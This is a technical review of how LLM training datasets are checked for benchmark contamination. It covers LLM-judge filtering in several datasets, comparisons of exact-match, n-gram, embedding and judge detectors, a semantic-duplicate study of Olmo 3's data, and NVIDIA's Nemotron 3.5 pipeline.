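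A judge can't always tell whether two answers agree without solving both problems, and under this prompt it could answer only "True" or "False". In one pair that Toshniwal and colleagues present as a detected paraphrase, the test item asks how many ordered triplets (a, b, c) of rational numbers are the roots of x³ + ax² + bx + c = 0, and the generated question asks the same about real numbers. The rational triplets are (0, 0, 0), (1, −2, 0) and (1, −1, −1). Over the real numbers there is a fourth, with a ≈ 0.565, so the answers differ and the judge should have said "False". Deleting the question was still sensible, since anyone who has found all four triplets has also solved the test item.

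The check also covered only the generated questions, so the original MATH training questions stayed in the dataset, including those that restate test items. It looked for overlap with only the four chosen tests. When a harder benchmark called Omni-MATH came out after the team had finished training, they found about 1.4% of its questions in their data.

### The recipe spreads

In *DeepMath-103K*, He, Liang and colleagues (2025) applied the method to human-written questions, most of them from the forum Math StackExchange. In *MegaScience*, Fan, Wang and Liu (2025) cite both earlier datasets for their method. The largest part of their dataset, TextbookReasoning, consists of questions they extracted from 12,800 university textbooks.

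| | OpenMathInstruct-2 | DeepMath-103K | TextbookReasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding model | multi-qa-MiniLM-L6-cos-v1 | paraphrase-multilingual-MiniLM-L12-v2 | BGE-large-en-v1.5 |
| Test items per question (k) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Judge | Llama 3.1 405B | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.3 70B |
| Benchmarks | 4 | 14 | 13 |
| Criterion | Very similar wording, same answer | Identical or a paraphrase | Very similar wording, same answer |
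| Order of each pair | Both | No swap described | No swap described |
| One positive verdict deletes the question | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Questions checked | 569,000 | 2,869,000 | 728,767 |
| Judge calls, at most | 5.7 million | 14.3 million | 3.6 million |
| Questions removed | About 50,000 | First of three filters that together left 95,000 | 76,927 |

Fan and colleagues kept the wording of the 2024 prompt but had the judge write an analysis before its decision, so that it could work out whether two answers agree. They also kept the instruction to disregard names, which suits a maths problem about Fred and Gwen but is riskier in medicine, where a question may depend on the name of a drug.

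### The cost of searching from the training side

All three teams reversed the 2023 tool's search by looking up the k nearest test items for each training question. With T test items and N training questions, this changes the number of judge calls from k × T to k × N. Showing the judge each pair in both orders doubles the number of calls.

OpenMathInstruct-2 compared 569,000 training questions (N) with about 6,400 test questions (T). Searching from the test side would have taken about 6,400 × 5 × 2 = 64,000 calls. Searching from the training side took up to 5.7 million, about 89 times as many.

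The extra calls make sense for generated data, where rewordings come in clusters. If 20 of the 77 imitations of one MATH question restate the same test item, a search that retrieves only five training examples for each test item (k = 5) would leave at least 15 of those 20 in the training data.

Adding benchmarks requires no extra judge calls, because one search covers all the tests. But the shortlist has only five places for items from all of them, so with more benchmarks a matching item is more likely to be left off.

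Toshniwal and colleagues had a model judge each pair of questions in both orders because its answer can depend on which question comes first. A second try also helps catch rewordings. If a judge recognized 84% of rewordings in each order and its errors were independent, two tries would catch 97%.

Deleting a question on any positive verdict also increases false positives. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless pairs, again with independent errors. A clean question with ten verdicts has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6% chance of deletion, and one with five has a 4.9% chance. The first figure is higher than the 9% that Toshniwal and colleagues removed in total. Real errors are not independent, since a judge that wrongly flags a pair in one order will often do so in the other, so the loss would be smaller. Still, a removal rate of 9% doesn't by itself show that the data contained many leaks.

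### Nine in ten competition problems

He et al. reported that their pool contained 90% of the problems in AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. It also contained 76.6% of MATH500, a 500-problem sample of the MATH test, and 33.6% of OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems.

The team gave one example of the judge's matches from each of the two competitions, and neither pair is a paraphrase. The AIME problem is to count the paths of length 16 across an 8×8 grid that change direction exactly four times, and the answer is 294. In the matching forum post, someone asks why a formula gives the number of routes across a 20×20 grid, with no condition on turns. That number is about 138 billion.

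In the AMC problem, coins are worth 6, 10 and 15 cents, and the solver must find the largest amount that no combination of them can make, then add its digits. The amount is 29, so the answer is 11. The matching question uses coins of 3, 5 and 9 paise and asks only for the amount, which is 7. The two questions share a method, but both flags are false positives under a criterion of "identical questions or paraphrases".

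Such errors inflate a contamination rate especially when the search starts from the training questions, because one test item can appear on many questions' shortlists and a single wrong flag marks it as leaked. If an item appears on 1,000 shortlists and the judge wrongly flags one harmless pair in 500, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. Searching from the test side with k = 1 gives each item only one chance of a false alarm, so contamination rates from the two search directions are not comparable.

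Some of the 90% is probably real contamination, since the pool included NuminaMath-CoT, a large collection of competition problems. It is unclear how much, because He and colleagues describe no human check of the verdicts. They compared the finished dataset with MATH500, looking for strings more than 90% alike, and found none. That rules out near-verbatim copies but not rewordings. They had also added 8,000 problems from another dataset after the decontamination step.

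### A quarter of the medical questions

Fan and colleagues published their removals by subject:

| Subject | Before | After | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 109,192 | 81,638 | 25.2% |
| Economics | 1,725 | 1,296 | 24.9% |
| Biology | 70,102 | 52,850 | 24.6% |
| Chemistry | 37,890 | 32,157 | 15.1% |
| Physics | 46,889 | 41,443 | 11.6% |
| Computer science | 18,843 | 17,742 | 5.8% |
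| Mathematics | 444,126 | 424,714 | 4.4% |
| All | 728,767 | 651,840 | 10.6% |

Medicine loses nearly six times the share of questions that mathematics does, and the reason is unclear. Medical textbooks and exams may contain the same standard questions. Three of the 13 benchmarks are also medical, which gives a medical question more test items to match. Alternatively, the criterion may be too loose for short factual questions. Two questions about different symptoms of one disease can have similar wording and the same answer, yet test different knowledge. A person could distinguish between these explanations by reading a few hundred flagged pairs, but the description of the pipeline includes no such check.

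Toshniwal and colleagues mention manual inspection after the judge, but they don't say how many verdicts they inspected or what share were wrong. They give more detail about another filter in the same project, which used Llama 3.1 405B and a separate scoring model to find solutions with faulty reasoning. They read 20 of the flagged solutions and found that only about 60% were faulty. Finding faulty reasoning is a different task from detecting contamination, but the result shows that many of a strong model's flags can be wrong.

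### What the removals did to scores

Toshniwal's team does not report training a model with the flagged questions left in, and neither does He's team in the 2025 version of its paper. Fan and colleagues did this for TextbookReasoning and for three science datasets by other developers. Those developers had checked for contamination with n-gram overlap, but the judge still flagged thousands of questions in each of their datasets. Fan's team trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on each of the four datasets before and after decontamination, and averaged the scores over 14 benchmarks.

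| Training set | Questions removed | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCP-116K | 19,000 (7%) | 55.31 | 53.68 |
| Nemotron-Science | 164,000 (27%) | 56.60 | 56.15 |
| TextbookReasoning | 76,927 (11%) | 58.57 | 58.33 |
| NaturalReasoning | 66,000 (6%) | 57.13 | 57.44 |

Fan and colleagues took the three drops in score as confirmation that the judge had removed contaminated questions. But a smaller training set can also lower a score, and deleting the same number of questions at random would have been a proper control.

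Another of their experiments, meant to find the best way of choosing a subset, comes close to such a control. They trained the model on random portions of three of the decontaminated datasets. Dropping 54% of TextbookReasoning at random lowered the score by 2.15 points, so the 0.24-point loss from removing 11% may be due to the smaller dataset alone. For Nemotron-Science, dropping a random 61% lowered the score by only 0.11 points, while the judge's smaller cut lowered it by 0.45. This is some evidence that the judge removed questions that were inflating the score, but the gap is small and the team gives no margin of error.

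SCP-116K provides the strongest evidence of real contamination, since removing only 7% of its questions lowered the score by 1.63 points. Removing the flagged medical questions from TextbookReasoning should have lowered the average for the group of six subject tests that includes the three medical ones, but that average went from 65.12 to 65.15. Either the flagged questions were mostly harmless, or training on them did little for this model.

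### Four detectors on the same data

These experiments compare data with and without the judge's cuts, but not the judge with other detectors. Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*, made that comparison while building a cybersecurity chatbot at Cisco. They checked ten public training sets against general and security benchmarks, searching from the test side, and reported the percentage of each benchmark found by four methods:

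- Exact match looks for the whole test item in the training data.
- N-gram overlap uses 8-grams and flags an item if more than half its tokens align with a training text.
- Embedding similarity flags a cosine of at least 0.8, and leaves pairs above 0.95 to exact match.
- The last method has an LLM judge check the embedding matches.

| Training set | Benchmark | Exact match | N-gram overlap | Embedding | Embedding and judge |
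|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | HumanEval | 0 | 0 | 100 | 46.3 |
| Tülu 3 | GSM8K | 0 | 0.15 | 82.99 | 4.4 |
| Tülu 3 | MATH | 0 | 0.30 | 52.58 | 5.3 |
| Tülu 3 | CyberMetric-500 | 0 | 0 | 28.00 | 0.6 |
| OpenOrca | GSM8K | 0 | 0.08 | 90.60 | 0.8 |
| Open-Platypus | MATH | 97.80 | 42.78 | 99.78 | 91.0 |
| Primus-Reasoning | CTIBench-MCQA | 33.40 | 32.04 | 13.48 | 10.2 |

Depending on the detector, none, 46.3% or all of HumanEval appears to be in Tülu 3, a general collection of 939,000 training prompts. The name of one Tülu 3 source indicates that it had already been decontaminated against HumanEval. The 46.3% could be leaks that the earlier filtering missed, or ordinary programming exercises such as summing the numbers from 1 to n.

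On GSM8K, the judge kept only about one in twenty of the items that embedding similarity had flagged. School maths problems closely resemble one another, as do MMLU's algebra questions. Security texts are also alike and share much of their vocabulary. One benchmark question is about what could go wrong if a developer compares two strings with `==` in a security check. The embedding search matched it to a general explanation of `==` and `===` in JavaScript, with a cosine similarity above 0.75.

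The last two rows of the table are useful because the makers of those training sets had disclosed that the sets contained benchmark material. All four methods detected it, but they disagreed about how much there was. In Open-Platypus, n-gram overlap found fewer than half as many MATH items as exact match did. A verbatim copy shares all its word runs with the original, so the shortfall probably comes from a limit in how the team ran the n-gram check. On CTIBench-MCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about cyber threats, the judge confirmed fewer than a third as many items as exact match found. One likely reason is that the embedding step sets aside near-identical pairs before the judge sees them. The judge's column therefore does not count all contamination.

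It also may not cover every embedding match, because Weerawardhena and colleagues write that they validated "a subset" of the high-similarity ones. They don't name the judge model. They call the step "Human-in-the-Loop Verification", but the only reviewer they describe is a language model.

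## The search of Olmo 3's training data

The checks in the previous section covered collections of questions, each a small part of a model's training data. The Allen Institute for AI released Olmo 3 together with its training data, which made a wider search possible. Spiesberger and colleagues searched that data for semantic duplicates of test items, then trained models on duplicates to measure how much the duplicates raise test scores. They first published their results in February 2026 and had revised several figures by November.

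### Five datasets and four benchmarks

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the institute trained the model in stages, each with its own data. Spiesberger's team sampled the two largest datasets and searched the three smaller ones in full.

| Dataset | Contents | Size | Share searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 Mix | Mostly web text, for pretraining | 6 trillion tokens | 1% |
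| Dolmino Mix | Selected maths, code and question-answer text | 100 billion tokens | 1% |
| Dolci SFT | Requests with answers to imitate | 2 million prompts | All |
| Dolci DPO | Pairs of a better and a worse answer | 260,000 pairs | All |
| Dolci RL | Problems for which the model earns rewards | 169,000 prompts | All |

The samples kept the proportions of the original sources, so a topic that made up 2% of the text also made up about 2% of the sample. The team compared texts with llama-embed-nemotron-8b, an embedding model that ranked second on a public leaderboard at the time.

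Two of the four benchmarks, MBPP and CodeForces, test programming. MBPP has 257 short Python tasks, and CodeForces has 468 competition problems. MuSR has 250 murder mysteries, each a long story that ends with a choice between two suspects. ZebraLogic has 1,000 logic puzzles, such as working out who lives in which house and owns which pet.

The researchers first read the closest matches themselves. For MuSR, the highest cosine similarities were around 0.4, and none of the matches was a duplicate. They concluded that Olmo 3 had never trained on anything like these mysteries, which later made MuSR useful for experiments. For ZebraLogic, they found word-for-word copies. For MBPP and CodeForces, they used an LLM judge. They selected the 0.1% of texts most similar to each item and gave the judge either the nearest 100 of these or a random 100.

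### What counted as a duplicate

*Soft Contamination and Local Generalization*, an interim version of the paper by Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), illustrates a semantic duplicate with an MBPP task and a text in Dolmino. The task is "Write a function to flatten a given nested list structure", which means turning, for example, [1, [2, 3]] into [1, 2, 3]. The benchmark's solution keeps a pile of unfinished lists and takes items off it one at a time, while the Dolmino text uses a function that calls itself on every inner list. The two programs look quite different, but anyone who has learned one can pass the test item.

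The first judge was Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's faster models. For each pair, it returned a verdict, a confidence score, a written reason and a label for how the two tasks were related. The MBPP prompt instructed it to ignore any code and compare only the tasks. A harder training task counted as a duplicate if solving it would trivially solve the test task.

The CodeForces prompt was looser. The model had to judge whether "exposure to the corpus problem during training could help solve the test problem". Two problems qualified if they shared a key insight, but not if they shared only a standard technique.

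A stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, then judged the pairs that Gemini 3 Flash had flagged. It also received Flash's reasoning, with a warning that the reasoning might be wrong. It had to decide whether the training problem gave "significant algorithmic insight" needed for a major part of the test problem. A training problem can meet that standard without being enough to solve the test problem, so this prompt is also broader than the definition the team used to label pairs by hand.

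One CodeForces pair that the team presents as duplicates is doubtful for a different reason. Both problems involve counting the pairs of positions in a list that satisfy the same divisibility rule. The test item is the hard version of a problem, which differs from the easy version only in allowing lists of up to 500,000 numbers. The training problem allows only 100,000, so a program that solves it may be too slow to pass the test.

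The judge compared tasks and ignored solutions, so a duplicate can also contain a wrong answer. For an MBPP task about the volume of a sphere, the matching text is a line of C-style code that multiplies by `(4/3)`. C drops the remainder when it divides one whole number by another, so 4/3 becomes 1 and the volume comes out a quarter too small. For another MBPP task, sorting a dictionary by value, the benchmark's solution puts the largest value first, but the text judged equivalent puts the smallest first.

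A rewritten CodeForces problem has a similar fault. In the problem, Alice and Bob take turns eating cakes, and Bob tries to limit how many Alice gets, but the program in the training text picks Bob's moves to help her. Each of the three texts exposes a model to a test question but may not help the model answer it.

### Checking the first judge by hand

To test Gemini 3 Flash as a judge, Spiesberger and colleagues labelled some pairs themselves and ran the model ten times on each. They report 190 pairs, but the tables in the November version add up to 219. The last two columns show how often the judge's label meant that the pair was a duplicate.

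| Human label | What the training text does | Duplicate? | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Restates the item almost word for word | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Equivalent | States the same task in other words | Yes | 100% | 96.5% |
| Subset | Sets a broader task that includes the test item | Yes | 69.6% | 83.5% |
| Superset | Covers only part of the test item | No | 4.3% | 5.5% |
| Related | Shares a technique or insight | No | 0% | Not used |
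| Unrelated | Has nothing useful in common | No | 0% | 4.5% |

The judge recognized nearly every restatement, but it missed 30.4% of "subset" pairs on CodeForces and 16.5% on MBPP. In a subset pair, the test item is a special case of the training task. The judge wrongly flagged at most 5.5% of any kind of non-duplicate.

These percentages are based on 23 pairs per label for CodeForces and 20 for MBPP, which had only one exact duplicate to test. The 30.4% miss rate is seven pairs out of 23, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 50%. A judge that wrongly flagged 12% of unrelated pairs would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of making no mistakes on 23 of them.

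The ten runs mostly agreed with one another, with a kappa of 0.78 for CodeForces and 0.90 for MBPP (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). The comparison with human labels matters more, because the runs could agree with one another and still be wrong.

### Why the flags needed a second judge

Precision, as noted earlier, depends on how common duplicates are among the candidates. If π is the share of candidates that are duplicates, r the judge's recall and f the share of harmless pairs it flags, then:

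precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Take the judge's results on the harder MBPP pairs, with r = 83.5% and f = 5.5%, and give it 10,000 candidates:

| | 40% duplicates | 1% duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicates among the candidates | 4,000 | 100 |
| Duplicates flagged | 3,340 | 84 |
| Harmless texts flagged | 330 | 545 |
| Precision | 91% | 13% |

Recall makes little difference here: at 70%, close to the CodeForces result for subset pairs, precision would be 89% and 11%.

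Both columns resemble situations in the study. When the researchers drew 100 texts at random from the 0.1% nearest to an MBPP task, about 40 were duplicates on average. For the 468 CodeForces problems, they took at least 100 candidates per problem and confirmed 1,150 duplicates in total, so duplicates made up at most about 2.5% of the candidates.

Because true duplicates are so rare, having a second judge check the flagged pairs can greatly improve precision. If the second judge had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent, then at 1% duplicates it would keep 70 of the 84 correct flags and only 30 of the 545 false ones, raising precision from 13% to 70%. Recall would fall, since the two judges together would find 70 of the 100 duplicates, compared with 84 for the first alone. The second pass would add little work because it would cover only 629 of the 10,000 texts.

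The actual improvement was probably smaller, because both judges are Gemini models that may share errors, and the second judge read the first's argument before deciding. The hand-labelled results are only for the first judge, so they do not measure how much the second pass helped.

### How much of each benchmark has a duplicate

Spiesberger and colleagues found at least one duplicate for every MBPP task and for 75.9% of CodeForces problems (77.5% in the February version). All five datasets contained duplicates of MBPP tasks. Duplicates of CodeForces problems were most common in the pretraining sample and in the SFT and DPO sets. Easier CodeForces problems were somewhat more likely to have a duplicate.

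The paper argues that the judge's errors make such estimates too low, because it misses more subset pairs than it wrongly flags superset pairs. This is reasonable for the number of duplicate pairs, but weaker for the share of problems with at least one duplicate. A problem with three duplicates still counts if the judge misses two of them, while a single false flag is enough to count a clean problem.

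If each judge wrongly flagged 5.5% of harmless pairs and their errors were independent, both would flag about 0.3% of them. A clean problem with 100 candidates would then have a 26% chance of at least one false flag. The true rate for CodeForces may be much lower, since the first judge wrongly flagged only one of 69 harmless pairs, but nobody has measured it precisely enough to say.

Checking only the closest match leaves less room for such errors. By this measure, 28.4% of CodeForces problems and about 90% of MBPP tasks have a duplicate. The CodeForces figure is probably too low, because the closest text by cosine similarity is often not the duplicate. It suggests that contamination by this definition is common even if many of the other flags are wrong.

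The definition of contamination matters at least as much as the judge's errors. The team had another language model sort all 1,150 CodeForces pairs and 1,200 of the MBPP pairs by type. About 27% of the CodeForces pairs and 30% of the MBPP pairs state the same problem, either nearly word for word, reworded, or translated into another human or programming language. In most of the others, the training problem is more general or asks a different question that the same algorithm solves.

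If only restatements counted, about 310 CodeForces pairs would remain. These could cover at most two-thirds of the 468 problems, and fewer if some problems have several restatements. So a developer who considers practice on the same algorithm legitimate learning would report a lower contamination rate from the same search and verdicts.

### The copied logic puzzles

The ZebraLogic result holds even when only exact copies count. Spiesberger and colleagues checked the ten closest matches to each puzzle and found that Dolci RL contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the benchmark, with solutions. Among puzzles with a grid of 4 × 4 or larger, the share was at least 70%. The interim version gave 70% for the whole benchmark.

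These copies should have been easy to catch. Ettinger and colleagues list ZebraLogic among their evaluation benchmarks, and they filtered all the post-training data against those benchmarks. Their rule was to remove any training text that contained at least half of a test item's 8-grams, and an exact copy contains all of them.

The filter may have missed the copies because of an exception that the developers added to reduce false positives. They ignored matches on generic phrases, which they chose for each benchmark by inspection. Logic puzzles consist largely of stock sentences about houses and neighbours, so the exception may have covered too much. Or part of the data may never have gone through the filter. Either way, the copies are evidence of a fault in how the developers applied word matching, and exposing it would not have required a reworded test item.

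The effect on the score is harder to determine. Olmo 3 Instruct, the version for ordinary chat, scored 18% on ZebraLogic after training on the SFT data, 28.4% after the DPO data and 32.9% after the RL data. The authors think the last rise is likely due to the copies. But the score rose more at the DPO stage, where they found no duplicates, so the model was already improving without them. Reinforcement learning on other problems could account for some of the final 4.5 points, and a second training run without the copies would show how much.

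Leaked test questions do not always raise a model's score. Ettinger and colleagues found the whole of GSM8K in data for an earlier stage of training, yet the model did better after training on the cleaned version. They cite an explanation from the developers of Marin, another open model, that the leaked questions were formatted differently from those in the test.

### Training on duplicates

Spiesberger and colleagues tested how duplicates in training data affect benchmark scores. They created duplicates of half of each benchmark, trained Olmo 3 Instruct on them, and then tested the model on that half and on the unseen half.

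MuSR's stories are easy to vary because a program builds each one from a tree of facts about the suspects' means, motives and opportunities. The team could write a new story from the same tree, or change facts about the innocent suspect without changing the culprit. For MBPP, they reworded the tasks and wrote new solutions, which they ran against the benchmark's tests. For ZebraLogic, they reworded the puzzles, reordered the clues or replaced one category with another, such as colours with shapes. Claude Opus 4.5 then wrote worked reasoning for the model to imitate.

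| Benchmark | Score before | Training texts | Seen half | Unseen half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0 | Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 |
| MuSR | 66.0 | New stories from the same trees | 85.8 | 86.2 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | Reworded tasks, new solutions | 55.1 | 53.6 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | Reworded puzzles | 39.2 | 36.2 |
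| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | All three changes | 28.0 | 28.4 |

The model gained about 20 points throughout MuSR, including on mysteries it had never seen, so it cannot have been recalling answers. It had learned how to solve this kind of mystery. That skill did not carry over to True Detective, another set of detective puzzles, where its score stayed between 28% and 30%. Training on texts that merely resembled the mysteries barely changed the MuSR score.

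The paper calls this "shallow generalization", meaning that a model improves on a benchmark's type of question, including new examples, without improving on related tests. If this is common, keeping the exact test items out of the training data is not enough to make the score a good measure of wider ability.

The other two benchmarks support this account less. On ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates had almost no effect on the score, and the most heavily altered puzzles lowered it by about nine points. The authors suggest that the combined changes made the puzzles and their worked reasoning too different from the test. If so, a text can fit the definition of a duplicate even though training on it doesn't help a model answer the test item, or makes it do worse.

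The results on MBPP are mixed. Training on exact copies helped mainly on the tasks the model had seen. Training on reworded tasks raised the score on unseen ones by 7.2 points, but each of the two scores has a standard error of 3.4, so the difference could be chance. The same training raised the score on HumanEval, a different benchmark, from 55.3 to 67.0, which is a larger gain than on MBPP. The paper attributes this gain to the quality of the training texts, which had a comment above each line of code. It looks more like ordinary learning about Python than a narrow adaptation to one test.

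The worked reasoning also contributed to the gains. When GPT-4.1 mini wrote it in place of Claude Opus 4.5, the MuSR scores ended at about 82 rather than 86 or 87.

### A more realistic dose

Half a benchmark in concentrated form is far more than a model would encounter in training by accident, so the team ran another experiment with fewer duplicates. They used MBPP to estimate how many to include. Of the 0.1% of training texts nearest to a given MBPP task, about 40% were duplicates of it, or 4 in every 10,000 training texts.

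They took 10,000 ordinary chat examples and replaced 500 of them with duplicates of 125 MuSR mysteries, four for each. They trained three models on this mixture and on the clean original, asked each model every question 20 times, and averaged the results. These are the scores after ten passes through the data:

| Model | Seen half, clean data | Seen half, with duplicates | Unseen half, clean data | Unseen half, with duplicates |
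|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 52.5 | 69.4 | 51.0 | 62.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 60.4 | 73.6 | 59.0 | 68.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 62.3 | 77.6 | 63.3 | 74.7 |

Training on the duplicates raised scores on unseen mysteries by a statistically significant 10 to 11 points in all three models. Training Olmo 3 on the same amount of exact copies gave no gain on the unseen half, where it scored 51.2. The model seems to have learned something from varied restatements that it did not learn from repeated copies.

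The agreement among three models is good evidence that a small share of duplicates in training data can matter, but the share tested may not be realistic. The estimate comes from elementary Python tasks, whereas the search found no MuSR duplicates in Olmo's data. The rate for CodeForces was also tiny. The team confirmed about two and a half duplicates per problem after searching some 350 million texts.

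The effect of the duplicates on Olmo 3 also depended on the number of passes. After five passes, they had made no significant difference on either half. After ten, there was an 11-point gap on the unseen mysteries, partly because the clean model had fallen from 57.4 to 51.0, while the model trained on the duplicates had risen from 56.5 to 62.4. Qwen3.5 showed large gains after five passes, so the pattern varies by model.

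All three models started close to 50%, the score expected from guessing between two suspects. The clean data contained no murder mysteries, so the experiment compared a model trained on the task with one that was not. Testing a third mixture, with 500 new mysteries that don't duplicate test items, would show whether duplicates are needed for the gains. The equal gains on both halves in the earlier experiment suggest that they may not be.

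### Leaks or ordinary coverage

Spiesberger and colleagues accept that a duplicate can result from "independent reinvention" rather than a leak. For MBPP, that is almost certainly the usual explanation, because its tasks include finding the volume of a sphere and reversing the vowels in a word, and programmers have set each other such exercises for decades. The team estimates that 4 in 10,000 texts duplicate any given task, which implies about 140,000 duplicates of each task in the 350 million texts searched. Copies of the benchmark could account for only a tiny fraction of those.

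It follows that "100% of MBPP" describes how ordinary the tasks are more than how carelessly anyone handled the benchmark.

The paper responds that the origin of a duplicate doesn't change what the score means. If a model has practised every task in some form, a high score shows that it can do familiar tasks but is little evidence that it can do unfamiliar ones. The paper acknowledges that developers may reasonably aim to train on every common task, so that users seldom need anything unfamiliar. It answers that developers should then say so, and that a model trained on many tasks may still be unable to handle new ones. This seems right when MBPP is used to measure general reasoning, but the overlap matters little when the benchmark is used to measure whether a model can write simple Python functions.

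CodeForces is a more interesting case because its problems are meant to be new when contestants first see them. Some of the matches are clearly rewritten versions of the test problems, with the same names and numerical limits, which makes them hard to explain as independent work.

The low removal rates for word matching, at most about 6.5% on either benchmark, also need careful interpretation. The Olmo developers had already filtered the post-training data against evaluation benchmarks that included an extended version of MBPP. For MBPP, the test therefore measured only what an earlier round of string matching had left in the data.

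CodeForces does not appear in the chat evaluation suite that Ettinger and colleagues list, so they had little reason to filter for it. This may be why 15.3% of the CodeForces pairs are near-verbatim, compared with 2.2% of the MBPP pairs. The CodeForces duplicates are therefore weak evidence that their filter failed.

On both benchmarks, the judges' verdicts served as ground truth. If the judges wrongly called a pair a duplicate, a string rule that correctly kept the text counts as having missed a duplicate. Only a larger set of human labels could separate those cases from real misses.

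Most developers still report using word matching. Spiesberger and colleagues reviewed the published decontamination methods for nine models or model families and found that every method the developers named compares strings. Google's Gemini 2.5 report also mentions a semantic check but doesn't explain how it works.

The authors believe they underestimated the number of duplicates, because they searched only 1% of the pretraining data and the judge missed some of the duplicates it was shown. Developers of larger models also use more text and often rephrase it on purpose, which creates duplicates at scale. These are good reasons to expect more duplicates in other models' data, but the rate could differ in either direction, and outsiders cannot search that data. The authors also warn against concluding that Olmo 3 is unusually contaminated, since the search was possible because its developers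 published their training data, which most other developers do not.

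## NVIDIA's pipeline for Nemotron 3.5

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, NVIDIA's October 2026 report on two open models, describes how the company checked its post-training data, used for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL), against 30 benchmarks. NVIDIA ran this check before training and deleted what the judge flagged, while Spiesberger's team ran a similar search on data that had already been used to train a model. NVIDIA also published its settings and the judge's full prompt.

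Contaminated data can harm a model as well as distort its scores. NVIDIA uses benchmark scores to monitor training and to choose which saved version of a model to keep, so leaked questions can lead it to keep a worse version.

The pipeline does not cover earlier stages of training. Both models build on older Nemotron models. For the software-engineering data used to train Super before post-training, NVIDIA mentions decontamination against only SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, and does not describe the method. NVIDIA also used CoDeC, a method from *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025), to check trained models for traces of benchmarks.

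### One pair in a million

NVIDIA does not state how many texts it compared, but the percentages it reports allow an estimate. The pipeline removed 20,671 training samples, about 0.09% of the total, which implies about 23 million samples. The removed samples matched 1,808 benchmark questions, or 6.0%, which implies about 30,000 questions. Pairing every sample with every question gives roughly 690 billion pairs, which would take a judge 22 years to read at a thousand verdicts a second.

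The judge flagged around 3% of the pairs it read. Each of the 20,671 removed samples had at least one flagged pair, so the judge read at least about 690,000 pairs (20,671 / 0.03). If the true number is close to that minimum, the judge read one pair in a million, and comparisons that take less compute ruled out the rest.

The pipeline works in four steps:

1. Reduce each training sample to its problem statement, and strip out any text that recurs throughout its dataset.
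2. Compare the sample with every benchmark question by shared word runs and by embedding similarity, and shortlist the closest samples for each question.
3. Send a shortlisted pair to the judge if its embedding similarity is at least 0.75 or its word overlap is at least 0.5.
4. Delete the sample if the judge gives any of its pairs a contaminating label and a severity of 3 or 4.

The first step prevents matches on boilerplate, such as an instruction to put the final answer in a box. But in a dataset of logic puzzles like those Olmo 3's filter missed, it could also remove the sentences that identify the puzzles.

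NVIDIA searched the problem statement, which is the user's turn in SFT data and the prompt in RL data, but not the answers. This matters for a benchmark like Terminal-Bench, which tests whether a model can work at a computer's command line. Each of its tasks comes with an instruction, a reference solution and a set of tests, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026). The search would miss a training answer that reproduced the solution if the request before it looked different from the task's instruction.

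### How the shortlist works

Word overlap is the share of the benchmark question's word runs that also occur in the training sample, using runs of 8 and 13 words. The first section's question about the baker who sells 70 rolls contains thirteen 8-word runs, and changing "each" to "apiece" breaks eight of them. The remaining five give an overlap of 38%, below the 50% limit, so this comparison would miss the altered question. The advantage of dividing by the number of runs in the question is that a copy scores 100% even inside a very long document.

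To measure embedding similarity, NVIDIA cut the sample and the question into 512-byte windows, each starting 256 bytes after the previous one. An English letter takes one byte, so a window holds about 80 or 90 words. A small model, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, turned each window into a vector, and the pair's score was the highest cosine between any window of the sample and any window of the question. Because neighbouring windows overlap by half, any passage of up to 256 bytes fits whole inside at least one of them. The baker question has fewer than 100 characters, so a copy in the middle of a long document would fit in one window with some of the surrounding text.

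The shortlist for each benchmark question holds the 20 samples with the highest combined score, plus the top two by word overlap and the top two by embedding similarity. That is at most 24 samples per question, or about 720,000 pairs for all 30,000 questions. The estimated number of judged pairs is at least 690,000, so either nearly every shortlisted pair passed the limits in step 3, or NVIDIA drew up separate shortlists for different parts of the data, which it processed in batches.

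The judge was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It ran at temperature 0, which makes a model choose its most probable next word each time, so repeated runs give nearly the same verdict. NVIDIA cut each text to 8,000 characters, keeping the beginning and the end. The embedding search uses windows and can find a test question in the middle of a very long sample, but the judge could miss that question because it reads a version without the middle.

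### Six labels and a severity score

The 2023 judge could answer only "True" or "False". NVIDIA's judge first writes one sentence of reasoning, then chooses one of six labels. To see how they differ, suppose a benchmark contains this question:

"A rectangular garden is 3 metres longer than it is wide and has an area of 40 square metres. What is its perimeter?"

The garden measures 5 by 8 metres, so the answer is 26. Here is a training text for each label:

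| Label | Training text | Contaminating? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct copy | A rectangular garden is 3 metres longer than it is wide and has an area of 40 square metres. Find its perimeter. | Yes |
| Paraphrase | The length of a carpet exceeds its width by 3 feet, and it covers 40 square feet. How far is it around the edge? | Yes |
| Answer leakage | A rectangular garden of 40 square metres is 3 metres longer than it is wide. What does it cost to fence it at 7 dollars a metre? | Yes |
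| Method leakage | A rectangular field is 5 metres longer than it is wide and has an area of 84 square metres. What is its perimeter? | Yes |
| Style overlap | A square lawn has sides of 6 metres. What is its area? | No |
| No contamination | Write a short poem about autumn. | No |

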